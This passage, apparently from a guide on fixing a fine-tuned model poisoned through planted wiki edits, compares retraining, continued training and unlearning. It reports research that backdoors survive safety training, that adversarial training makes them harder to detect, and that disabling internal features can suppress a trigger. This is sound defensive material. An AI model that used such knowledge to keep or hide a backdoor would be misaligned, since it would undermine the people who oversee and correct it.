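Retraining means fine-tuning the original base model again on the corrected dataset. Only this option guarantees that the removed text had no direct influence on the new model. It doesn't help with planted pages that nobody has found, or with a base model that was already poisoned.

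The computing cost of fine-tuning is often modest. If the example company's pairs average 250 tokens, they total 10 million tokens, about as many as the Slack messages that Lazerowitz trained on for $83.20 in 2023. Fine-tuning a large current model would cost more, but the staff time for checking the new model could easily exceed the training cost.

Continuing to train the faulty model on clean data is less dependable. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere found in 2024 that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. Training against deliberately difficult prompts made the backdoors harder to detect. Correction works better when the team knows exactly what is wrong, as Souly and colleagues found when correcting unwanted German output. Training on the right extension would probably fix the answer to the clerk's question, but it would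 leave the effects of the contractor's other edits in place.

Unlearning methods change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that ordinary safety fine-tuning doesn't dependably clean a model, but that specialised removal can reduce the risk. One such method worked better than ordinary training in the models tested, and it didn't require knowing the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched language when given a trigger. Disabling certain internal features suppressed the switch, although the features that detected the trigger weren't always those that controlled the behaviour.

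These methods are most attractive when retraining would be very expensive, for example after continued pretraining of a large model on an entire archive. But the company can test only for behaviours it thinks of, so it can't be sure what effects remain.

Retraining also depends on having kept the snapshot. A company that has deleted it can export the wiki again, but by then staff will have changed many other pages. If the new model stops giving 4410, nobody will be able to tell whether removing the contractor's edit was the reason.
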